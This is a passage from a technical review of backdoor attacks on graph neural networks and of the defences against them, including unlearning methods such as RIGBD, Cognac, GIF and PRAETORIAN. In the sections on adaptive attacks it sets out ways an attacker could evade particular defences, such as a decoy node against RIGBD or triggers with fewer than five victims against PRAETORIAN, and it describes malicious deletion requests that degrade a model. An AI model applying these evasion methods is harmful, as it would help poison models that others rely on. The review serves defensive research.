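MADE reduced the average ASR to between 0% and 3.3% on the eight datasets. The highest ASRs for individual networks were 7.00% for the GAT on AIDS and 5.71% for the GCN on PubMed. On AIDS, the ASR stayed below 8% as the injection rate rose from 5% to 20%, and accuracy fell by less than 3% when the injection rate was 20%.

Average accuracy was within about four points of the undefended networks' accuracy, and higher on PROTEINS and ENZYMES. But four of the 24 networks lost more than five points. GraphSAGE on Cora fell from 79.33% to 64.93%, the GCN on PubMed from 81.86% to 71.67%, the GAT on PROTEINS_full from 74.43% to 64.57%, and the GAT on Flickr from 44.33% to 36.04%. Lin and colleagues don't explain these losses. The other networks on the same datasets did much better, so a defender would need to check each network's accuracy separately.

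To compare the unlearning steps, Lin and colleagues gave ABL and MADE the same isolated graphs. Both methods then removed the backdoor, but ABL's accuracy still dropped significantly while MADE's stayed high, so poor isolation doesn't explain all of ABL's failures. Lin and colleagues credit MADE's advantage to its masks, but MADE also replaces ABL's unlimited loss with one that fades. Running the adversarial loss without masks would show which change matters more.

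### Unlearning or filtering

After training, MADE still recomputes the masks at every layer for each new graph, so they can weaken a trigger before its signal spreads. A low ASR could therefore mean either that the weights no longer respond to the trigger or that the masks keep it from reaching the weights.

Lin and colleagues report no test with the masks off, so their results don't establish that the weights have unlearned the backdoor. They also describe the method inconsistently, calling it "Masked Unlearning" in the title but presenting the masks in their list of contributions as a way to remove triggers "instead of using the unlearning paradigm".

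There is also reason to doubt that the weights change much. The warm-up is ordinary training on all the data, including the poisoned graphs, so it may start to form a backdoor. If the masks then hid the triggers perfectly, the adversarial loss would train the network on graphs with no visible triggers and do little to change its response to them. In practice the masks leave part of the signal, so some unlearning probably occurs.

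For node classification, MADE is closer to a filter, since it learns no masks and sets an edge's weight to 0 unless both ends are in the clean group. As printed, the formula also multiplies a flagged node's own representation by 0. The node then receives nothing from its neighbours or from itself, so every flagged node would get the same prediction. If that prediction wasn't the target label, the ASR would be 0%, even if most of the flagged nodes were misclassified.

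This matters if someone copies the weights into a standard GNN without MADE's masks. Measuring that GNN's ASR would show whether the weights are safe on their own.

### Triggers that work on a clean model

RIGBD changes the model's weights, and the model then classifies new graphs without masks or edge deletion. The RIGBD paper reports that a model trained without the poisoned data can still be vulnerable, so the method is meant to do more than reproduce such a model.

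In the test by Zhang and colleagues mentioned earlier, DPGBA's triggers had an ASR of 34.72% on Cora, where chance is 14.29%, even though the GCN had trained without them.

An attacker can mislead a GCN that has no backdoor, because the GCN has correctly learned that linked papers often share a subject. If a paper has one real neighbour and the attacker adds a node that imitates the target class's usual neighbours, half of the paper's neighbours are now evidence for the target class.

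Zhang and colleagues don't say what they did with the labels of the 40 poisoned Cora papers. If those papers kept the target label after losing their triggers, the wrong labels could have raised the ASR. But the researchers describe the resulting data as clean, and the mechanism is plausible in any graph where neighbours help to predict labels. Finding all the poison would then be only a partial defence, as would retraining from scratch.

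### RIGBD's training loss

RIGBD trains a new GNN from random weights, using the flagged nodes V_s and the target label y_t that its search has identified:

$$\min_f \; \sum_{i \in V_s} \log f(v_i)_{y_t} + \sum_{j \in V_L \setminus V_s} \ell\left(f(v_j),\, y_j\right)$$

V_L is the set of labelled nodes, and f(v_i)_{y_t} is the probability that node i has the target label. The first sum lowers this probability on the nodes that RIGBD flagged, and the second is ordinary training on the others. If the probability for a flagged node falls from 0.9 to 0.1, its term in the first sum falls from −0.11 to −2.30.

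For a poisoned node, this is the same as ABL's gradient ascent, because log p is the usual loss with its sign reversed. It also has no lower limit. The methods differ when the search flags a clean node by mistake. If the target label is 5 and the node has label 2, ABL lowers the probability of the correct label, 2, while RIGBD lowers the probability of label 5, which is wrong for that node. RIGBD also flags few clean nodes, and its new GNN doesn't start with a backdoor. These differences probably explain why it keeps its accuracy, though nobody has tested them separately.

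DPGBA is the hardest attack to defend against in the RIGBD experiments, because outlier detection had already reduced the ASR of GTA and UGBA to about 2% or less. The table gives the results for DPGBA.

| Dataset | No defence | Outlier detection | ABL | RIGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 97.7 / 83.3 | 94.3 / 83.6 | 86.7 / 79.3 | 0.0 / 85.2 |
| PubMed | 98.6 / 85.2 | 91.3 / 85.1 | 48.6 / 79.5 | 0.0 / 84.6 |
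| Flickr | 90.8 / 44.9 | 90.4 / 43.6 | 30.4 / 41.7 | 0.0 / 43.8 |
| OGB-arxiv | 95.6 / 65.7 | 93.3 / 65.5 | 52.6 / 63.9 | 0.0 / 65.2 |

Across all three attacks and six datasets, RIGBD's attack success rate never exceeded 0.34%, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.1 points. On three small graphs with low homophily, the attack success rate was between 0% and 3.7%.

### When the search misses poisoned nodes

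RIGBD's training also works when its search misses some of the poisoned nodes. On PubMed with 240 triggers, the search found only 66.2% of the poisoned nodes, but the ASR was 0.01%. In the earlier test on OGB-arxiv with deliberately weak settings, the search found 17.4% of the poisoned nodes (about 98 of 565). Training with RIGBD's loss left an ASR of 1.86%, compared with around 80% after only deleting the triggers it had found.

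Zhang and colleagues explain that the search finds the triggers that affect predictions most. The triggers it misses are weaker and more or less resemble the ones it finds, so unlearning the strong triggers also counteracts the weak ones.

That explanation has to account for a large effect, because the printed loss counts every node equally. If all the triggers had the same effect, about 467 missed nodes would train the model to give the target label, only 98 flagged nodes would train it not to, and the backdoor should survive. Alternatively, the code may average the two groups separately, as ABL does, which would give the flagged nodes much more influence. Flagging a random 17.4% of the poisoned nodes would test whether RIGBD depends on finding the strongest triggers.

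PRAETORIAN, the defence introduced in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, also uses gradient ascent. It deletes the flagged nodes from the graph used for ordinary training, then applies gradient ascent to them in the original graph, covering both the trigger nodes and their victims. Its average ASR was 0.55%, with an accuracy loss of 0.62 points. For earlier defences in the same tests, the abstract gives an average ASR of more than 20% and the introduction gives 35% or more. Neither figure is specific to RIGBD, but the paper criticises RIGBD for often failing on other trigger designs and attack strengths.

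### When the attack success rate is too low

A model that ignored the trigger would still give some inputs the target label by mistake. RIGBD's accuracy on Cora is about 85%, so if its errors are spread evenly over the six wrong classes, about 2.5% of papers from other classes should receive the target label. But the reported ASR is 0.01%. If the test also includes papers that belong to the target class, the model must misclassify nearly all of them.

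MADE's results on ENZYMES show a larger gap. At an accuracy of 39.6%, a network whose errors were spread evenly over the five wrong classes would give the target label to about 12% of the proteins from other classes, but all three networks had an ASR of 0%.

The most likely explanation is that the models have learned to treat the trigger as evidence against the target label. Both training losses reward this because they lower the target label's probability on poisoned examples without requiring the model to predict the correct label. The models may also predict the target class less often in general, although RIGBD's high clean accuracy makes this less likely in its case.

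A model that avoids the target label when the trigger is present stops the original attack, but it still responds to the trigger. An attacker could add the trigger to an input that belongs to the target class and make the model misclassify it. Comparing accuracy on target-class inputs with and without the trigger would reveal this, but neither the MADE nor the RIGBD experiments include that comparison.

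## Deleting known poisoned data from a trained graph model

Sometimes a model's owner learns about poisoned data only after training. For example, the owner of a model trained on a citation network might discover that some of the papers are fake. The owner then has the graph, the trained model, and a possibly incomplete list of poisoned nodes or edges.

Retraining without the known poisoned data can be slow on a large graph, and it leaves in any poison that hasn't been identified. Most graph unlearning methods are faster but assume that all the poisoned data is known. *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories* (Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues, 2025; first posted in December 2024) introduced Cognac, a method designed to work when only some of it is known.

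### How far a deletion spreads

Unlike deleting a training image, deleting a node immediately changes the model's outputs for other examples, because the model uses the node's features to compute its neighbours' representations.

*GIF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) shows that in a GCN with k layers, deleting an edge affects nodes up to k steps from either end, and deleting a node affects nodes up to k + 1 steps away. The extra step arises because the GCN's edge weights depend on how many neighbours each node has. In the four-node graph from the first section, B is two steps from D, so D's feature can't reach B in one layer. But deleting D leaves A with fewer neighbours, which raises the weight on the edge between A and B from 0.354 to 0.408. B's value after one layer therefore rises from 0.85 to 0.91.

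In well-connected graphs, a small deletion can affect most of the nodes. *Adaptive Graph Unlearning* (2025) reports that with a two-layer GNN, deleting 1% of the nodes affects over 70% of the rest in Photo and Computer, two networks of products that customers buy together. In the version of Photo that Kolipaka and colleagues use, 1% is about 75 products, with an average of 32 neighbours each. Those products could have up to 2,400 direct neighbours, about a third of the graph, not counting the neighbours of those neighbours, which a two-layer GNN also reaches.

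### Retraining one part of the graph

GraphEraser limits the computation needed for retraining by dividing the graph before training. It adapts SISA, a method for images and text that splits the training data at random into parts called shards and trains a separate model on each. To delete an example, the owner retrains only the model whose shard contains it.

GraphEraser, the method introduced in *Graph Unlearning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), keeps closely connected nodes in the same shard, because a random split would cut many of the graph's edges. One version uses label propagation, in which each node repeatedly adopts the most common shard among its neighbours. On Cora's 2,166 training papers, standard label propagation produced shards of 2 to 113 papers, so GraphEraser adds a limit on shard size. The other version groups nodes by both features and connections. A separate model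 trained on each shard then classifies every new node, and GraphEraser combines the predictions using learned importance scores.

Retraining by shard gives the strongest guarantee of the methods in this section, because afterward no shard model has been trained on the deleted node. The importance scores and the division into shards may still reflect the node unless the owner recomputes them. GraphEraser was about 2 times faster than full retraining on the smallest dataset and 36 times faster on the largest.

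Those speeds are possible only when the deleted nodes fall in a few shards. If an attacker poisons 40 randomly chosen Cora papers and the graph has 20 shards, about 17 shards will contain at least one of them, so the owner saves little time by retraining only those shards.

### Estimating the change in the weights

GIF, short for graph influence function, estimates how retraining would change the weights and applies that change directly. An ordinary influence function makes the estimate from the deleted examples alone:

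$$\Delta\theta \approx H^{-1}\sum_{i \in D}\nabla\ell\left(f(i; G),\, y_i\right)$$

D is the set of deleted nodes, G is the original graph, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of a node's loss with respect to the weights θ. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the gradient of the total loss changes with the weights.

The formula assumes that the loss on every remaining example stays the same after the deletion, which is true for images but not for connected nodes. Wu and colleagues add the affected neighbours, N, and compare their gradients before and after the deletion:

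$$\Delta\theta \approx H^{-1}\left[\sum_{i \in D \cup N}\nabla\ell\left(f(i; G),\, y_i\right) - \sum_{i \in N}\nabla\ell\left(f(i; G'),\, y_i\right)\right]$$

G′ is the graph after the deletion. Suppose a model has a single weight and H is 50. The deleted node has a gradient of 2, and its one neighbour has a gradient of −0.5 before the deletion and −1.5 after it. The ordinary formula changes the weight by 2/50, or 0.04, while GIF changes it by (2 − 0.5 + 1.5)/50, or 0.06.

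For a model with 23,000 weights, H would have over 500 million entries, so GIF approximates the product in 100 rounds of small corrections instead of computing H or its inverse in full.

The next table gives results for a GCN after Wu and colleagues deleted 5% of the edges. Each cell contains the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the running time. CS is a network of 18,333 researchers, with edges between coauthors. The GraphEraser results are for the version with label propagation.

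| Method | Cora | Citeseer | CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.821 / 6.33 s | 0.732 / 7.52 s | 0.913 / 55.95 s |
| GraphEraser | 0.679 / 1.35 s | 0.556 / 1.69 s | 0.773 / 3.04 s |
| GIF | 0.822 / 0.16 s | 0.693 / 0.13 s | 0.914 / 0.26 s |

GIF matched retraining on Cora and CS but scored about four points lower on Citeseer.

Wu and colleagues also added edges between Cora papers of different classes, trained a GCN on the altered graph, and then deleted those edges. The ordinary influence function raised the GCN's F1 score by 5% to 10% compared with the corrupted model, and GIF added another 2.1% to 4.7%. They didn't test a model with the edges removed and its weights unchanged, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new weights.

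GIF has no guarantee for an ordinary GNN. Its derivation assumes a strictly convex loss, one with a single lowest point, and networks with several layers don't have one. *GraphGuard* (2023) notes that the first method with a formal guarantee covered only linear GNNs, and that GIF must be given the exact data to delete. If the list of poisoned data is incomplete, even a perfect estimate would only reproduce a model retrained with the remaining poison.

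### Larger deletions

GIF's derivation also assumes that the deleted part of the graph is tiny. Yin, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Unlearning via Embedding Reconstruction*, tested GIF with 10% of the nodes deleted. With a GCN, GIF's F1 score was 0.745 on Cora, compared with 0.808 for retraining, and 0.588 on Citeseer, compared with 0.697. The gap grew as they deleted more nodes.

But the size of the gap depends heavily on the experiment. Yin and colleagues ran two tests with SGC, a simplified GCN with no activation functions between its layers. Both deleted 10% of the nodes, but they used different shares of the nodes for training. Each cell gives the F1 score for retraining, then for GIF.

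| Training share | Cora | Citeseer | CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.803 / 0.746 | 0.695 / 0.587 | 0.893 / 0.833 |
| 80% | 0.836 / 0.818 | 0.676 / 0.626 | 0.894 / 0.919 |

On CS, GIF scored six points below retraining in one test and 2.5 points above it in the other. A different split alone seems unlikely to cause such a large change. GIF has a scaling factor that users must tune, so different tuning is another possible reason.

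GraphEraser also did worse on speed in the second test. It took 105.5 seconds on Cora, compared with 6.0 for retraining, apparently because the measurement included dividing the graph.

Yin and colleagues propose estimating what each deleted node contributed to its neighbours' representations and subtracting that contribution. Their method scored closer to retraining than GIF did in most tests. But it leaves the GNN's own weights unchanged, so any trigger response encoded in those weights would remain.

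### Learned deletion

GNNDelete also keeps the original weights. According to *Unlink to Unlearn* (2024), it inserts a small trainable layer after each GNN layer and applies it only to nodes near a deleted edge. One loss makes the deleted edge look like a pair of unconnected nodes, and another is meant to preserve the representations of nearby nodes. *Unlink to Unlearn* finds that GNNDelete also changes predictions for edges it should keep.

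This design isn't well suited to removing backdoors. The inserted layers don't act on nodes far from the deletion, so a new paper with the trigger could pass through the original network and still get the target label. Anyone who copied the weights without the inserted layers would also get the original backdoored model.

*Unlink to Unlearn* proposes a simpler method, UtU, which removes the unwanted edges when the model makes predictions and leaves the weights alone.

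MEGU, from *Towards Effective and General Graph Unlearning via Mutual Evolution* (2024), looks for the neighbours that the deleted items influence most. It trains the model to forget the deleted items and their influence on those neighbours, while keeping its other predictions close to the original model's. This last objective can preserve the effect of any unidentified poison in the other nodes. Neither GNNDelete nor MEGU guarantees that the result matches a retrained model.

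### How Cognac finds affected nodes

Cognac starts with the known poisoned nodes. If the owner has a list of poisoned edges instead, it uses the nodes at their ends. It then looks for the nodes they have affected most:

1. It inverts the features of each known node, replacing every value x with 1 − x. A paper with word features (1, 1, 0, 0) becomes (0, 0, 1, 1).
2. It runs the model on the original graph and on the graph with inverted features.
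3. It measures how much the class scores of each nearby node differ between the two runs.
4. It selects a small percentage of nodes with the largest differences.

The selected nodes can include poisoned ones that aren't on the owner's list, since changing a known node's features may strongly affect them too.

Selecting nodes this way gave about 5% higher accuracy on the affected classes than selecting them at random from the same neighbourhood. Using the entire neighbourhood worked about as well but took longer. On Cora, Kolipaka and colleagues also replaced this step with MEGU's search, which took eight times as long and lowered accuracy on the affected classes from 75.5% to 48.7%.

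### How Cognac alternates its objectives

Cognac then alternates between two kinds of training. The first adjusts the representations of the affected nodes. For an affected node v, it picks a neighbour p that isn't on the list and a known poisoned node n, and minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(z_v^\top z_p\right) - \log \sigma\left(-z_v^\top z_n\right)$$

Here z is a node's representation and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The product of two representations is high when they point in similar directions, so minimizing this loss moves v towards p and away from n. If v's product is 2 with p and 1 with n, the loss is 0.13 + 1.31 = 1.44. Lowering v's product with n to −1 reduces the loss to 0.44.

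Kolipaka and colleagues offer a proof that this training always increases the separation, but it has a gap. It relies on the following lower bound being positive, where a and b are the two products and G is the maximum size of their gradients:

$$\sigma(-a)\|\nabla a\|^2 + \sigma(b)\|\nabla b\|^2 - 2G^2$$

Because σ is always below 1, the first two terms add up to less than 2G², so the bound is always negative. In the paper's measurements on Cora, the separation does increase.

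Cognac's second kind of training works on the labels. Like ABL, it uses gradient ascent on the known poisoned nodes and gradient descent on all the others. But Cognac takes one step of each in turn, with separate optimisers, so the owner can choose a smaller step size for ascent.

The descent data still contains any poison the owner hasn't found. In one Cora experiment, 222 of the 1,491 training papers had false labels. If the owner identified 5% of those, or 11 papers, the other 211 would remain among the 1,480 used for descent. Cognac therefore has to make ascent on a few papers outweigh the false labels of many others, without damaging the rest of the model.

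### Tests with false edges and labels

Kolipaka and colleagues mainly tested two attacks on a pair of classes. One added edges between nodes of the two classes, and the other swapped some labels between them. Neither attack uses a trigger. They measured accuracy on the two affected classes and on the remaining ones. They also included an "oracle", a model trained on the full data with every error corrected.

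GIF, MEGU and UtU failed to restore accuracy even when the model's owner had a complete list of the poisoned data. UtU's failure shows that removing the poisoned edges isn't enough once the model has been trained on them. Cognac recovered most of the lost accuracy with only 5% of the poisoned data identified, and on OGB-arxiv it did more than 10% better than retraining.

Goel and colleagues had found that retraining an image classifier can fail when the owner knows only part of the poisoned data. On graphs, established unlearning methods failed even when the owner knew all of it.

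A longer list can even make unlearning worse. The next table gives accuracy on the Cora classes affected by the label attack. This accuracy was 42.0% before unlearning and 73.0% for the oracle. The first figure in each cell is for deleting the listed papers from the graph, and the second is for unlearning only their features and labels while leaving the papers and their citations in place. SCRUB, an unlearning method for ordinary classifiers, trains a student model to differ from its teacher model's outputs on the deleted examples and match them on the rest.

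| Method | 25% of poison identified | All poison identified |
|---|---|---|
| Cognac | 67.8 / 64.8 | 69.3 / 77.2 |
| GNNDelete | 50.2 / 35.2 | 30.2 / 21.9 |
| MEGU | 33.4 / 40.8 | 32.1 / 41.2 |
| SCRUB | 60.7 / 45.7 | 29.0 / 41.1 |

SCRUB did worse with the complete list than with a quarter of it. Kolipaka and colleagues suggest that deleting many papers also removes correct citations, which the GNN needs to classify the papers that remain. After a backdoor attack, it may therefore be better to delete the fake trigger nodes, keep a real victim paper and its genuine citations, and correct only its label.

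Cognac sometimes scored higher than the oracle on the affected classes, but this may have lowered its accuracy on the others. In one Cora test, it reached 75.5% on the affected classes, compared with 71.1% for the oracle, while accuracy on the remaining classes fell from 60.6% to 56.6%. A model that predicted the two affected classes more often would show the same pattern.

### The feature-trigger test

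Kolipaka and colleagues also tested a trigger attack modelled on BadNets. They chose random nodes from one class, set certain features to 1 and gave the nodes a fixed target label. The table shows percentage accuracy on the victim class and then on the remaining data.

| Method | Photo | Cora | CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 33.9 / 95.0 | 25.6 / 67.4 | 0.0 / 89.3 |
| Retraining | 92.0 / 94.1 | 46.9 / 68.3 | 92.8 / 93.0 |
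| GNNDelete | 0.0 / 17.8 | 40.8 / 65.7 | 0.0 / 68.0 |
| MEGU | 17.5 / 81.5 | 1.0 / 61.5 | 0.0 / 88.7 |
| SCRUB | 92.7 / 93.8 | 64.1 / 68.0 | 72.1 / 92.7 |
| Cognac | 91.1 / 94.6 | 78.2 / 67.3 | 93.6 / 93.3 |

GNNDelete and MEGU failed to remove the poison. GNNDelete made some progress on Cora, but on Photo it also ruined the model's accuracy on the other classes. Cognac did far better than retraining on Cora and slightly better on CS. On Photo it was 0.9 points behind retraining, which is within the variation between runs. SCRUB, which does not use the graph's structure, did much better than the graph methods GNNDelete and MEGU.

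The paper doesn't report ASR for these models or make clear whether the test nodes carried the trigger. If they did, the ASR can't exceed the share of victim-class nodes that the model misclassified. Cognac would then have reduced the highest possible ASR from 66.1% to 8.9% on Photo, from 74.4% to 21.8% on Cora and from 100% to 6.4% on CS. The misclassified share would also be a stricter measure than ASR, because it counts any incorrect label as a failure. If the nodes had no trigger, the test measured damage to ordinary predictions, not a backdoor.

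Kolipaka and colleagues acknowledge that this wasn't the strongest possible attack. They also don't state what share of the poison they identified, so the test doesn't establish that Cognac can remove a backdoor when only 5% of the poison is identified. They didn't test UGBA or DPGBA, which attach new nodes to victim nodes.

Tuning gave all the methods an advantage that a real owner might not have. For each combination of attack, dataset and method, the researchers ran 100 trials and chose the settings with the best average accuracy on the affected and remaining validation data. To do this, an owner would need correctly labelled examples from the affected class and, for a backdoor, probably examples with the trigger.

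### Deletions that damage the model

Unlearning can worsen a model's predictions for the data its owner wants to keep. In *Graph Unlearning Meets Influence-aware Negative Preference Optimization*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this problem for edges. They replaced gradient ascent with a loss whose effect fades as the model forgets. With its main setting at 1, for example, the new loss is only a fifth as strong as gradient ascent once an edge's predicted probability has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1. Even so, on DBLP, a citation network, predictions for the retained edges got worse as the model forgot the deleted ones. They reduced this effect by giving the deleted edges more influence than the retained ones during unlearning.

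An attacker can also cause such damage deliberately through deletion requests, which privacy laws can oblige a model's owner to honour. *Attack by Unlearning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2026) describes an attacker who adds nodes that barely affect the model during training and later asks the owner to delete them. The table shows a GCN's accuracy before and after deletion with GIF. The added nodes amounted to 5% of the graph, and the row without an attack shows the effect of an ordinary deletion.

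| Deleted nodes | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary nodes | 85.0 → 84.6 | 73.6 → 72.0 | 83.1 → 81.8 | 43.6 → 43.5 |
| UGBA's nodes | 83.1 → 70.9 | 71.7 → 71.6 | 82.5 → 82.5 | 42.1 → 41.7 |
| Nodes designed for this attack | 81.6 → 61.0 | 73.8 → 20.7 | 83.5 → 24.4 | 43.2 → 28.6 |

The UGBA results are the most relevant to removing backdoors. UGBA's nodes aren't designed to cause damage when the owner deletes them, yet deleting them with GIF lowered accuracy by 12 points on Cora, though it hardly changed accuracy on the other three datasets. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy by 29 points on Citeseer and by almost nothing on PubMed or Flickr. The experiments didn't measure whether either method removed UGBA's backdoor.

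This attack exploits the difference between an approximate update and retraining. An owner who retrains on the remaining graph avoids the attack, because the new model is not trained on the attacker's nodes. An owner who can't retrain can at least keep the old weights and compare the two models' accuracy on trusted data before deploying the update.

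## Tests against attackers who know the defence

Once researchers publish a defence, an attacker can read how it works and design a trigger to get past it. This is called an adaptive attack. If a defence has not been tested against adaptive attacks, a low attack success rate (ASR) may only mean that older attacks shared a weakness that the next attacker can avoid.

Some attacks on node classification have already been designed to get past specific defences. UGBA was built to get past Prune, and in the RIGBD experiments on Cora it kept an ASR of 98.89% against that defence, compared with 17.63% for GTA. DPGBA was later built to get past outlier detection, and succeeded.

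### An attack on GCleaner's trigger search

GCleaner looks for a trigger that makes the model give similar outputs for different graphs. An attacker who knows this can train the model to give dissimilar outputs for graphs that carry the trigger. In the GCleaner paper, Zhang and colleagues add a term for this to the ordinary backdoor loss, which amounts to:

$$\mathcal{L}_{adapt} = \mathcal{L}_{atk} + \alpha \cos\left(F(G'_p),\, F(G'_q)\right)$$

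G′_p and G′_q are two graphs with the attacker's trigger, F is the model, and a larger α pushes their outputs further apart.

On the AIDS dataset, the attacker couldn't keep both a high ASR and high clean accuracy as α increased. Zhang and colleagues explain that spreading the triggered graphs apart also moves them away from the target class, which defeats the purpose of the attack. The attack still weakened the defence, because the search no longer found anything like the real trigger and instead found a change that fools the model in some other way. Unlearning that change made the model more robust but didn't completely remove the backdoor.

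The attacker's two aims don't have to conflict. Suppose the logits for "active" and "inactive" are (−8, −3) for one triggered molecule and (3, 8) for another. Both molecules get the target label, "inactive", with a probability of 99.3%, because the probability depends only on the difference between the logits, which is 5 in both cases. Yet the cosine similarity of the two outputs is −0.66. The AIDS results suggest that such outputs are hard to learn with this loss, but an attacker could look for a better loss.

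### An attack on GraphNAD's attention maps

GraphNAD trains the backdoored model to match a teacher's attention maps. Zhang and colleagues therefore modified GTA to also make the backdoored model's attention resemble a clean model's, which leaves the defence less to correct. Each cell gives the ASR, then the clean accuracy, in per cent.

| Dataset | Adaptive attack, no defence | Adaptive attack, GraphNAD | Ordinary GTA, GraphNAD |
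|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 91.3 / 75.8 | 5.0 / 65.8 | 1.5 / 72.6 |
| COLLAB | 95.8 / 78.2 | 0.0 / 66.0 | 0.5 / 77.6 |
| AIDS | 97.9 / 99.1 | 0.5 / 98.2 | 0.6 / 99.3 |
| Fingerprint | 100 / 59.9 | 7.9 / 58.8 | 3.5 / 59.0 |

Accuracy fell by 10 points on PROTEINS and 12 on COLLAB, losses that Zhang and colleagues call minimal. The target class in COLLAB is the smallest of three, with 15.5% of the graphs. A network that stopped predicting that class would have an ASR of 0% and lose at most 15.5 points of accuracy. The COLLAB result is consistent with this, so it is weak evidence that GraphNAD removed the backdoor.

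The attack also targets only the attention term, one of GraphNAD's two extra loss terms. The relation term alone removed much of the backdoor in the earlier ablation, so an attack that imitated both a clean model's attention and its relations between layers would be a harder test.

### How an attacker could evade RIGBD

RIGBD deletes edges at random and flags the nodes whose predictions change most. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, it withstood a trigger with two links to its victim, the closest thing they tested to an adaptive attack. An attacker who knew the defence could add enough links that random deletion would rarely remove them all in the same round.

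RIGBD's cut-off is another possible weakness, because it assumes that the most unstable node has the target label. Suppose the attacker's target label is 5, but they also plant one decoy node with label 3 and an especially strong trigger. If the decoy is the most unstable node, the labels from most to least unstable are 3, 5, 5, 5 and so on. RIGBD would take 3 as the target, stop because the next two nodes have a different label, and flag only the decoy. All the real victims would stay in the ordinary training data. This follows from the published rule, but it would take an experiment to show how easily an attacker can make the decoy rank first.

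### PRAETORIAN's two scores

Two papers from May 2026 retested RIGBD and other node classification defences while introducing their own. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* bases its defence, PRAETORIAN, on the premise that every trigger must outweigh a victim's real neighbours to change the victim's label. A trigger can do this with many nodes acting together or with a few very influential ones, and PRAETORIAN looks for both.

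Its internal correlation score measures how predictable a node is from its surroundings. PRAETORIAN hides the node's features x and asks an auto-encoder to reconstruct them from the nodes nearby. If x′ is the reconstruction, the score is:

$$S_{int} = \frac{1}{\left(1 - \cos(x, x')\right)^3}$$

A cosine similarity of 0.9 gives a score of 1,000, while 0.5 gives 8. High scores are suspicious because the nodes in a trigger tend to repeat a pattern that the auto-encoder memorises. Outlier detection instead flags nodes that are hard to reconstruct, so DPGBA's ordinary-looking triggers escape it.

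PRAETORIAN computes a node's external influence score by hiding the node's features from a trained classifier and measuring how much the predictions for the node's neighbours change on average.

Neither the internal correlation score nor the external influence score is enough alone. On OGB-arxiv, GTA still had an attack success rate of 95.99% when the defence used only internal correlation, and UGBA had 99.06% when it used only external influence. With both scores, the rates were 0.00% for GTA and 0.05% for UGBA.

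PRAETORIAN combines the scores, cuts the ranked list at its largest gap, and keeps groups of at least five flagged nodes with the same label. It then unlearns the victims and their triggers. Deleting the flagged nodes and training on the rest instead left an average ASR of 66.07%, even though the search found about 95% of the victims and 91% of the trigger nodes. The few missed nodes may have been enough to implant the backdoor, or some triggers may work on a clean model, as DPGBA's did in the RIGBD experiments.

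### Adaptive attacks on PRAETORIAN

Four of the paper's nine attacks were already published, and the other five were designed to evade PRAETORIAN. The most successful of the five uses a single-node trigger, which has no internal links to detect. Its victims already belong to the target class, so hiding the trigger changes their predictions less. The table shows results for a version based on DPGBA.

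| Victims | ASR without a defence | ASR with PRAETORIAN | Victims found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53.7% | 18.1% | 28.0% |
| 20 | 70.9% | 15.8% | 33.0% |
| 40 | 67.0% | 0.4% | 60.5% |
| 160 | 81.2% | 0.0% | 89.9% |

Poisoning more nodes makes the attack easier to detect, which is the dilemma in the paper's title. With ten victims, PRAETORIAN misses most of them, but the remaining ASR is low. The accuracy of about 83% suggests these results are for Cora, where the chance level is 14.29%, so an ASR of 18.1% may include little or no backdoor effect. Testing the same one-node triggers on a clean model would show how much of that ASR comes from the backdoor.

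Another attack adds random noise to the trigger's features and spreads the backdoor over many victims. To reach an ASR of 80%, the attacker needed at least 80 victims or a very large trigger, and clean accuracy fell by more than ten points. Of the other three attacks, one optimised triggers against PRAETORIAN itself, one used weak triggers in training and strong ones at test time, and one used several target labels. None of these three left an ASR much above 2%.

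These attacks are also limited, because they all come from the researchers who designed the defence, and the smallest one in the table above has ten victims. PRAETORIAN ignores groups of fewer than five nodes, so an attacker with four victims might escape unless clean nodes with the same label brought the group up to at least five.

### How older defences did against the published attacks

The next table gives the ASR from the same paper, averaged over Cora, PubMed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv. GNNGuard is a robust GNN that gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes.

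| Attack | No defence | GNNGuard | Outlier detection | Prune | RIGBD | PRAETORIAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subgraphs | 53.9% | 20.9% | 43.8% | 28.1% | 26.2% | 0.3% |
| GTA | 96.5% | 12.6% | 48.3% | 33.2% | 68.7% | 0.2% |
| UGBA | 96.2% | 54.2% | 27.9% | 96.3% | 47.0% | 1.2% |
| DPGBA | 93.4% | 52.4% | 92.7% | 91.7% | 79.6% | 0.6% |

Prune and outlier detection were at a disadvantage because the researchers applied them only to the training graph, although a defender could also use them to remove triggers from new graphs. This disadvantage doesn't explain RIGBD's results, since RIGBD is meant to work without filtering new graphs.

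### Triggers made only of features

*Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* tests a different weakness, mainly with SPEAR, an attack that changes some of a node's features but no edges. In the paper's tests, SPEAR changes 2% of a node's features, with a minimum of five. On Cora, that is about 29 of 1,433 features. Because SPEAR leaves edges unchanged, RIGBD has no trigger edge to delete, and the paper reports that dropping edges affected the nodes SPEAR attacked no more than it affected clean nodes.

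The paper's own defence, CoGBD, compares each node's features with the combined features of its neighbours. The paper calls their similarity feature-based homophily:

$$\mathcal{H}(v) = \mathrm{sim}\left(x_v,\, \mathrm{AGGR}\{x_u : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\}\right)$$

Suppose a paper has the features (1, 1, 0, 0) and its neighbours' features average (1, 0.5, 0, 0). The cosine similarity between the two is 0.95. If an attacker changes the paper's last two features to 1, the similarity falls to 0.67.

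CoGBD trains a network to reconstruct each node's features and those of its neighbourhood, then flags the 3% of nodes with the largest errors. It removes the edges of suspected trigger nodes and applies gradient ascent to suspected victims, with a weight that depends on the reconstruction error. On OGB-arxiv, removing this weighting lowered accuracy by two to five points.

The printed formula for the weights contradicts its explanation. With the temperature set to 1, a node whose error is two standard deviations above average would get a suspicion score of 0.12, but according to the explanation, the score should be high. The minus sign in the formula is probably a mistake.

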